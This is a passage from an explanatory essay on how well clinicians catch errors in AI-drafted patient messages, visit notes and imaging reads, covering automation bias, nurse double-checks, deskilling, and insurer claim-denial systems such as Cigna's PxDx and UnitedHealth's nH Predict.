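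Every sentence of the advice makes sense for a stomach virus. But vomiting with great thirst can also signal diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a child without enough insulin builds up acid in the blood and can die without prompt treatment. A doctor who checks the draft line by line will find nothing to correct. To catch the error, the doctor has to think about what could cause these symptoms before accepting the draft's answer, which takes much of the effort of writing the reply. A plausible draft makes this harder because people struggle to think beyond the most obvious solution, a problem AHRQ calls functional fixedness.

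### Four wrong drafts out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues tested doctors in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

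In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors each reviewed four AI drafts containing errors. The average doctor missed two thirds of the wrong drafts, so about 53 of the 80 went out uncorrected. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. Five caught the error involving ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

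Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the wrong reply unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that took any edit as proof of careful review would have concluded that these doctors had checked the draft carefully.

The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their replies from scratch, so it can't show how many errors the drafts caused. Some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis on their own, or given the same outdated vaccine advice from memory. The patients were also fictitious, so the doctors had no prior knowledge of them to draw on. On the other hand, more than one draft in five was wrong. If people overlook rare errors more easily, as the experiments on visual search suggest, doctors would miss a larger share of errors with an AI that seldom makes them.

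In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, by editing an AI draft, or by telling the AI what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted generic answers to the local hospital's practice. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than editing the text directly, but it introduced errors. A doctor who works this way has to review the draft again after each instruction, because the AI may alter a sentence that was already right.

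### Most drafts never reach a patient

Clinicians accept AI drafts much less often in live use than the simulation might suggest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,570 messages at Stanford and found that clinicians had used the draft for only 132, or 8%.

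The Stanford clinicians tended to discard the worse drafts. A second AI, which the researchers built to find errors, counted 0.69 errors per discarded draft and 0.27 per used one. Discarded drafts more often failed to answer the whole question, contained another patient's data or greeted the patient by the wrong name. Subtler errors, such as failing to say that the patient needed urgent care, were slightly more common in used drafts. This pattern would fit clinicians noticing obvious errors and missing subtle ones, but the evidence is weak. The increases in subtler errors were about one percentage point or less, or one or two messages among 132. The AI checker's labels also matched a physician's exactly for only half of 100 test messages, and it judged the drafts before clinicians had edited them.

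A doctor can also reject a draft without having spotted an error, just because it is too long. In a Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal conversations, AI drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, according to Shryock in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*.

Clinicians who do use a draft don't seem to rush. Researchers at New York University found that a draft cut the time to write a reply by about 20 seconds, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Those figures imply that a reply takes nearly five minutes without a draft and over four with one, far more than the 34 seconds available to the overloaded doctor in the earlier hypothetical example. These times are averages, though, and clinicians may still send some replies after only a glance.

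### Three measures of a review

The easiest figure for a hospital to collect is how often clinicians accept the AI's output, but this says little about whether they check it. Three measures need separate names:

- The agreement rate is the share of all outputs that the clinician accepts.
- The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the clinician rejects or corrects.
- The combined accuracy is the share of final results, after review, that are right.

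The table shows two invented clinics that each review 1,000 drafts and accept 95% of them. Clinic A has a good AI and careful reviewers. Clinic B has a poor AI, and its doctors approve 19 of every 20 drafts unread and replace the other, whatever it says, with their own reply. In both clinics, the replies that doctors write themselves are correct.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 55 | 200 |
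| Drafts accepted | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong drafts replaced | 50 | 10 |
| Correct drafts replaced | 0 | 40 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Detection rate | 91% | 5% |
| Combined accuracy | 99.5% | 81% |

An administrator who saw only the agreement rate could not tell these clinics apart. Calculating the other two measures requires identifying the wrong drafts without relying on the reviewing doctor.

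A high detection rate isn't enough for good results either, since reviewers can also spoil correct work. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the detection rate and s is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong, then

combined accuracy = (1 − e) × (1 − s) + e × d

assuming that the reviewer puts right every error they detect. The useful comparison is with the accuracy of the same clinicians working without AI. Reviewers who miss most of an AI's errors may still outperform clinicians working alone if the AI makes few enough of them.

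### Radiologists who see the AI's answer

Error detection is easiest to measure in imaging, because researchers can establish the right answer from biopsies, follow-up or expert agreement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

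In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without a commercial AI that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. The two readings were at least four weeks apart. The AI raised a false alarm on ten of the scans.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 fictitious breast cases. Each came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was badly wrong about half the time. The trainees then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine scan in a year.

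| Study and readers | Compared with | Right in that comparison | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Correct AI | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | Correct AI | 81% | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | Correct AI | 82% | 46% |
| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced | No AI | 63% | 23% |
| Kim and colleagues, moderately experienced | No AI | 60% | 47% |
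| Kim and colleagues, very experienced | No AI | 63% | 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early trainees | Correct AI | 77% | 45% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced trainees | Correct AI | 91% | 89% |

Kim and colleagues counted readers as right if they were certain that there was no aneurysm where the AI had wrongly marked one. Theirs is the only one of the three studies with a baseline without AI. In the other two, the gap between results with correct and wrong advice could partly reflect help from the correct advice rather than harm from the wrong advice. The early trainees chose the right next step for 92% of the cancers when the AI's estimate was right and for 48% when it was wrong, but it is unknown how they would have done without an estimate.

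The most experienced readers were the least affected in all three studies, though even they were right less than half the time when Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong. Dratsch's experiment may exaggerate the problem, because an AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases after a perfect start is unusually misleading. In the 2026 experiment, the false estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Smaller errors would be harder to spot, so that experiment may understate the problem for the advanced group.

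A reader who moves towards the AI's answer may still be thinking independently. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainees changed their rating because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When trainees became more confident without changing their rating, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they may not have re-examined their judgment.

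### Swayed by the AI and still better off

False alarms from the AI influenced the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study, but the radiologists still performed better overall with the AI. They found 97% of the aneurysms with it and 88% without it, and were equally good at recognizing patients who had none. They also read faster, at 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. Nearly all of the gain came from inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it, but seemed to raise more false alarms when they used it. However, the choice of scans favored the AI, because the researchers picked ones on which it had found real aneurysms or raised false alarms. The study therefore shows little about what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm, which many of the readers assumed would be rare.

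*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to calculate all three measures. Four radiologists in Strasbourg acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the first reader's marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The first reader was an AI in about half of the cases and another radiologist in the rest. The four radiologists made 1,760 second readings in total, counting each breast separately.

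The first reader was wrong in 446 of these readings, and the second reader corrected 213 of the errors. In the other 1,314 the first reader was right, and the second reader turned 68 of them into mistakes. So

agreement rate = (1,760 − 213 − 68) / 1,760 = 84%

detection rate = 213 / 446 = 48%

combined accuracy = (1,314 − 68 + 213) / 1,760 = 83%

These figures are approximate, because the paper's totals don't fully match (agreement is 87% in its text). Still, the second readers agreed with the first reader most of the time and caught almost half of the errors, three times as many as they introduced. This is good evidence that review can be a real check.

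The AI alone was right 74.0% of the time, and review by a radiologist raised this to 80.8%. But the average radiologist reading alone was right 84.5% of the time. Replacing the first radiologist with this AI therefore made the results worse, even though the second reader caught many of its errors. A more accurate AI could reverse this result, even with the same reviewers.

The second readers did not especially defer to the AI. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, their odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. They also corrected more errors when they knew the source of the first reading. Most of the corrections removed false alarms. Readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign lumps. They also dismissed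 13 marks that had correctly identified a cancer.

Radiologists have begun to review whole reports written by AI. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, one group of junior radiologists edited AI drafts while another wrote reports on the same patients from scratch. The edited reports received a mean quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those written from scratch. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* found that radiologists using AI in live practice worked faster with no loss of quality, though the study was not randomized. These results measure the combined accuracy or quality of the radiologist and the AI, not how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. A good AI could produce such results with little help.

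The AI may not make errors much more often than the reviewer does. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarizes a large study of chest X-rays in which readers judged that 18.5% of unedited AI reports and 17.8% of radiologists' reports had missed something. A reviewer who misses things about as often as the AI can still help if they miss different things. But according to *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, AI assistance has led pathologists to miss cancers.

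### Errors in AI-written visit notes

Researchers check visit notes against what people said during the consultation, since there is no biopsy to check them against. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and got 565 notes. Two AI models then tried to refute every suspected error. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived, and many of the surviving errors concerned allergies and medicines. Two of the three products also reported physical examinations after telephone calls. In one call the doctor said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note still described the patient's rash in its examination section.

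The scribes invented some names and dates because they had no access to a patient record. Excluding those errors lowers the figure to 24.8%. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When the researchers rechecked a fifth of the notes under different instructions, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Fox and colleagues work for a company that runs automated checks on AI output, so they have an interest in showing that such checks are necessary. But two clinicians, one of them not involved in the study, confirmed 32 of the 33 errors they reviewed.

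Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's comparison in which 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits contained made-up information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-based audit that compared 98 notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found a material discrepancy in every one. Nearly any note would fail such a strict standard, so an AI's error rate means little without a human rate measured in the same way.

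*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, as they used an AI scribe in real clinics to produce 7,545 notes in two months. The physicians graded 356 of the AI's drafts. They found that 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented information, and 9.3% had misplaced or misattributed details. In 5.3% of the drafts, they thought an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not recommended.

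### What editing shows

In the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes exactly as the AI had written them. The average share of words changed varied by physician, from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The physicians may have read the notes they left unedited, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they graded. They must also have edited many notes that contained no error, probably for style. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes clinicians who rewrote drafts to correct mistakes, fit the customs of their specialty, support billing or protect themselves legally. They edited the diagnosis and plan section most heavily, and some used the AI only for sections they considered reliable.

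But if physicians were just as likely to leave a note unedited when it contained a serious error as when it didn't, then about 0.8% of notes (14.9% × 5.3%), or about 60 of the 7,545 in the pilot, would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The true number is lower if physicians noticed the bad drafts and fixed them. Some physicians may also have edited a note but left the serious error in, as happened with the portal messages. Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals track the share of unedited notes over time, because an increase could be an early sign that physicians are paying less attention. It could also mean that the scribe has improved, so the hospital would need to audit some notes to tell which.

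Less is known about how long clinicians spend on a note before signing it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites simulations in which editing a draft note took 4.5 minutes on average. At that rate, a doctor with 20 visits a day would need an hour and a half to edit the notes. The doctor in the earlier example had 51 seconds per note.

The same review cites evidence that checking can be very effective. When people checked notes produced by speech recognition, the share with a significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. But hospitals have often employed transcriptionists to correct dictated notes before the doctor signs them, so doctors may have caught only some of these errors. Speech recognition errors also tend to be obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole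 into "plantenzorg", meaning plant care. Any cardiologist who reads the sentence will notice that. An AI scribe's more dangerous errors are fluent and medically plausible, such as a wrong dose of a drug the patient does take.

### Errors that the reviewer can't see

A doctor reviewing a note compares it with their memory of the visit, and that memory may be poorer when a machine takes the notes. AHRQ points to the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study usually graded their notes about four hours after the visit. They could report an omission only if they remembered what was missing, so the true share may be higher than 18%.

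Doctors can't catch some errors by comparing the note with what they remember of the visit. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of these into the note and the other carried 12. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have heard the same mistakes from the interpreter, so the note would match what they remember.

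The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians miss omissions more often than false statements, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to question. Fox and colleagues note in their second paper that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. In another study they cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. AI checkers do miss omissions more often. Across eight ways of setting up an AI to judge notes, it could usually tell a note with an added or altered fact from a correct one, but it did little better than chance when a fact was missing. Hospitals therefore can't simply assign the search for omissions to a second AI, although the researchers got better results when they had it list the facts from the conversation and look for each one in the note.

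Another company's comparison suggests that unaided clinicians may overlook many errors. Fox and colleagues report that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of a set of AI-written notes, while clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians caught errors in about a quarter of the faulty notes. If it was too strict, they caught a larger share. The researchers did not say which figure was more accurate.

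### Planting errors in live use

None of the field studies measured how often clinicians catch errors in ordinary work, and the experiments that did measure this used artificial cases or an unusually high share of errors. Hospitals could measure it by planting known errors in real drafts. Airports already do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

In a hospital, the software would alter one draft in 200, for example by changing a dose or deleting a warning to seek urgent care. If the doctor corrected the error, the software would record a success. If the doctor pressed send without correcting it, the software would hold the message, show the doctor the change and restore the original for another review. The hold would have to be completely reliable, since a planted error that reached a patient would be indefensible. Planting errors only in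 messages that can wait would reduce the risk further.

If one draft in 200 contained a planted error, a doctor who reviewed 30 drafts a day would see about 33 planted errors in a working year of 220 days. That is too few to judge an individual, because a measured detection rate of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 33% to 67%. Fifty such doctors would see 1,650, enough to estimate the group's rate to within two or three percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if doctors differ a lot. The hospital could also randomly assign some doctors to a rate of one planted error in 20 drafts. If rarity makes people miss errors, those doctors should catch a larger share than the others.

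To find out whether reviewed drafts are better than no drafts, the hospital would also have to withhold the AI's draft for a random sample of messages and have experts grade all the replies without knowing which had started as AI drafts. Biro's simulation had no baseline of replies written without a draft.

A hospital could measure how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted visit notes without planting any, if patients agreed to let it keep the recordings of their visits. Auditors would compare each recording with the AI's draft and the signed note, and count how many of the draft's errors the doctor had removed. If about 31% of drafts contained an error, 500 drafts would include roughly 155 faulty ones, enough to estimate the share that doctors corrected to within about eight percentage points. The auditors would have to define an error in advance and also apply that definition to notes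 that doctors had written without AI.

Planting errors would also affect the result, because doctors who know that some drafts contain them will probably read more carefully. The result would therefore apply only to hospitals that keep planting errors. A hospital could see the more careful reading as a reason to continue.

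## Do training, context and authority make a reviewer effective?

A hospital that planted errors would learn how many its clinicians catch, but not why they miss the rest. A reviewer may lack information about the patient, or may have heard the AI's answer before forming an opinion. They may know too little about how AI goes wrong, or have lost the skill to do the task alone. They may also see the error and let it pass because they would be worse off for objecting. How much reviewers improve when each problem is fixed is evidence about whether institutions or the limits of attention are mainly to blame.

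### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. In 2021 his doctor ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed a lack of vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A Cigna medical director, a doctor who reviews claims, signed the denial letter. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, that director denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

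The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justified each. If a claim paired a test or treatment with a diagnosis not listed for it, the software marked the claim for denial, and a medical director signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor told the reporters. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's gender.

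Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors. The directors lacked information more than time, though. They had the authority to approve any claim, but they saw only the claim itself, which could not have given them a reason to approve it. Even with an hour for each claim, they could only have compared it with the list again, as the software already had.

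Cigna may have set up the review this way to save money. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it expected would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. Former executives said that denying a claim after the usual review by a nurse and a doctor can cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 per claim, that review would have cost about $3.6 million, so the plan would have saved money only if Cigna skipped it.

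Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, and that no patient loses care, because the review comes after the treatment. But Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that requiring it would be inefficient, since the list only identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

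Muney has a point, because doctors can put their judgment into a rule once instead of repeating it for every claim. If the rule has no exceptions, reviewing each claim adds nothing, but neither does the medical director's signature. This rule did have exceptions. When van Terheyden appealed, an independent reviewer read the records and found the test medically necessary. Another Cigna doctor had earlier upheld the denial because the records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. So a reviewer with access to the records can still be wrong. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so few cases would reach an outside reviewer.

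Patients have sued over PxDx in California and Connecticut. In its answer to the California suit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary. By then the judge had dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs from the case. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides proposed arguing over class-action status from October 29 to March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027, so a verdict on whether these reviews were adequate is at least a year away.

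PxDx is an extreme case, and it involves payment rather than treatment, but it shows that a qualified doctor's approval can be worthless as a check. We don't know how much better the directors would have done with the records, because Cigna never tried that on the same claims.

### A second checker who already knows the answer

Hospitals have relied on one person checking another's work since long before AI. In children's wards, where nurses calculate many doses from body weight, a second nurse often has to check a drug before the first one gives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched and recorded how 298 nurses gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 young patients.

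Most nurses carried out the required double checks but rarely worked independently of each other, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning. The researchers called a check "primed" if the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. In a conclusion reproduced by the nursing website IVTeam, they wrote that primed checks "conferred no benefit" over a single nurse's check in either the number or severity of errors.

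Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and is prescribed 15 mg per kilogram of a drug, which comes as a liquid containing 24 mg per milliliter. The correct dose is 180 mg, or 7.5 mL. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and gets 315 mg, or 13.1 mL. If the second nurse starts from the chart, they get 7.5 mL, and the two have to find out why they disagree. If the first nurse says "21 kilos, so 315 milligrams, 13.1 mils", the second will probably multiply 21 by 15 and agree, having checked the arithmetic but not the weight.

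Let m be the share of errors that each nurse would miss alone, and k the chance that the second nurse simply accepts the first one's answer. Then

errors missed by both = m × [k + (1 − k) × m]

If two nurses each miss 20% of errors and check independently, 4% of errors get through. If the second nurse simply accepts the first nurse's answer half the time, 12% get through. If that happens nine times out of ten, 18% get through, which is hardly better than the 20% that one nurse would miss alone, and the hospital is paying for two. Even the 4% is optimistic, because two people who read the same misleading label tend to make the same mistake.

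When nurses double-checked without being required to, errors were less frequent and less serious. One explanation is that a nurse who asks for a check has a specific doubt, so the colleague knows what to look for. But careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes anyway. The study was observational, so the researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

Clinicians who review an AI's draft are nearly always primed, because they see its answer before they start. In the brain scan experiment, inexperienced readers did much worse on scans with a false alarm when they could see the AI's marks. But priming doesn't always make a check useless, since the radiologists in Strasbourg saw the first reader's marks and still corrected almost half of the errors. A second reader can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in a few seconds, whereas a wrong patient weight looks like any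 other number until somebody checks the chart.

The obvious remedy is for reviewers to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. They would then have to read each scan twice. They would also have to write each visit note themselves, which would leave little reason to use the AI for notes.

### Twenty hours of AI training

In a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how well AI-trained physicians cope with bad advice from a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

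Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual references. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then graded the reasoning.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
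|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors did harm only where they occurred, the effect on the three cases with wrong advice was twice as large. The physicians given that advice would then have been right on 54% to 62% of those cases, depending on whether one uses the adjusted gap. That is more than half, but well below the other group's roughly 90%. Consulting the model was voluntary, so some physicians may never have read the wrong advice, and the effect on those who did would be larger still.

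The trial can't show whether the training worked, because the researchers randomized the errors but gave everyone the course. If untrained physicians would have been right on 30% of those cases, the course was a great success, but nobody knows how they would have done. Like two of the imaging experiments, the trial also had no group without AI as a baseline. Two other trials can't show the effect of training either, because all their participants had had AI training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 physicians, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* enrolled 72.

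The trial does show that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians immune to automation bias, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions do not prevent it. A course can teach physicians that a language model sometimes gives a confident wrong diagnosis, but to notice that a particular diagnosis is wrong, they have to know enough medicine to think of a better one. In the imaging experiments, the most experienced readers were the hardest to mislead, and they differed from the others in their experience of reading scans, not in any special training in AI.

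### Colonoscopy without the AI

If experience protects reviewers, it matters whether working with AI erodes it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off.

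The study took place at four centers in Poland, which introduced AI in late 2021 and then randomly assigned each colonoscopy to be done with or without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) examined without AI afterwards, according to Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, though the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

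In a comment quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The design is weaker than the random assignment suggests, though, because the study compares later patients without AI to earlier ones. Chance decided which of the later patients had AI, but nobody randomized which doctors got used to the AI or when. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate.

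The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so a slightly younger group would lower the rate. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds after exposure to AI, but patients can differ in other ways, such as why they were examined.

Another possible explanation is that the doctors were busier. If the random assignment was roughly even, the centers performed about 1,300 colonoscopies after the change, compared with 795 before it. Unless the second period was much longer than the first, the doctors had many more patients to get through, and doctors find fewer adenomas when they hurry.

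Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Someone who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies seems unlikely to forget how to spot an adenoma within a few months. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software's mark, and searched less actively without it. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but it matters to the hospital because doctors might break a habit within days of working without the AI, whereas they would need months of practice to regain a lost skill.

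The study included only experienced doctors. Trainees who learn with the AI from the start may never acquire the skill at all, which is what Bainbridge feared for the operators of automated plants. That would hurt review in particular, because a doctor who checks an AI adds something only by finding what it missed, and the only way to do this is to search as though the AI weren't there. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure how many of the AI's misses the doctors caught, so weaker review is an inference from their result.

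### Permission to disagree

A reviewer who has the records, training and skill, and sees that the machine is wrong, can still approve its output. In a November 2026 paper in JMIR Human Factors, Mingels and Penders reanalyzed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians and their colleagues largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, yet the clinicians reported limited legal, organizational and structural support for dealing with errors or uncertainty in AI tools.

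The two groups also wanted different information. The AI experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output while working, and some had learned this by experimenting with the tool. For its exemption of software that a clinician can check, the FDA asks developers mostly for the kind of information the experts emphasized. A doctor who reads that a model has a specificity of 83% may still not know whether to phone the patient.

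Interviews with eight clinicians in one country can't show how common the problem is. The original interviews were about what information people need, not about authority, and no one measured whether clinicians with more support catch more errors. The interviews are useful mainly because they describe what clinicians think will happen if they object, which a log of clicks can't record.

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, runs nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of rehabilitation they will need. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five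 hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could hardly disagree with the program. If it applied to averages, they could keep one patient longer only by sending another home early.

An Optum spokesperson told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company does not use it to decide coverage. Whether the company does so is now the central question in a Minnesota lawsuit. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, but the families who sued say the tool made them. Because the contract promised human review, the quality of that review is now before the court.

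The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) may produce better evidence about authority than any study so far. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The company says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the documents should show whether it changed what it rewarded. The judge also cited a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it adopted nH Predict. The increase doesn't prove reviewers were afraid to object, because the company could have tightened its criteria at the same time.

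Potter also repeats the complaint's best-known figure, that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. This figure covers only the roughly 0.2% of patients who appealed, according to the complaint, though critics often call it the program's error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have looked again at the other 99,800. The appealed cases were probably the strongest, but the reversals do show that a reviewer outside the original process often disagreed with it.

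Under the Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families must ask for class-action status by December 31, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Humana faces a similar suit over the same program. According to the parties' *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), in August 2025 a judge dismissed the claims under state statutes but let four others, including breach of contract and fraud, go forward. Georgetown Law's case-tracking page, *Barrows et al. v. Humana Inc*, lists a new schedule from July 2026.

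### Separating the causes

| What the reviewer needs | Main evidence | Has an experiment varied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the patient | PxDx | No |
| An opinion formed before seeing the answer | Nurses' double checks, brain scans | Yes, the same radiologists read with and without AI |
| Training in AI | Qazi and colleagues | No, every physician had it |
| Skill at the task | Budzyń and colleagues, experienced radiologists | No |
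| Authority and support | Mingels and Penders, nH Predict | No |

Experiments support only the claim that seeing the machine's answer first makes reviewers less effective, and that evidence comes from nine radiologists and 20 scans. The need for patient information hardly requires an experiment in a case like PxDx, since nobody can catch an error without the facts that would reveal it. It is harder to say how much information is enough, because doctors in the portal-message simulation could see each patient's message and still missed two thirds of the wrong drafts. Training and authority plausibly help, but that has no experimental support so far.

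One trial could test four of these factors together. Suppose 160 clinicians each review 40 AI drafts, four of which contain a planted error. Each clinician's conditions are set by four coin tosses. The first determines whether they take an AI course beforehand, the second whether they see the full chart or a short summary, and the third whether they must write down their own answer before seeing the draft. The fourth determines how easy it is to reject a draft. Half of the clinicians can do so with a click, while the others must write a justification and receive a ranking of their speed, similar to the monthly scorecards that Cigna sent its medical directors.

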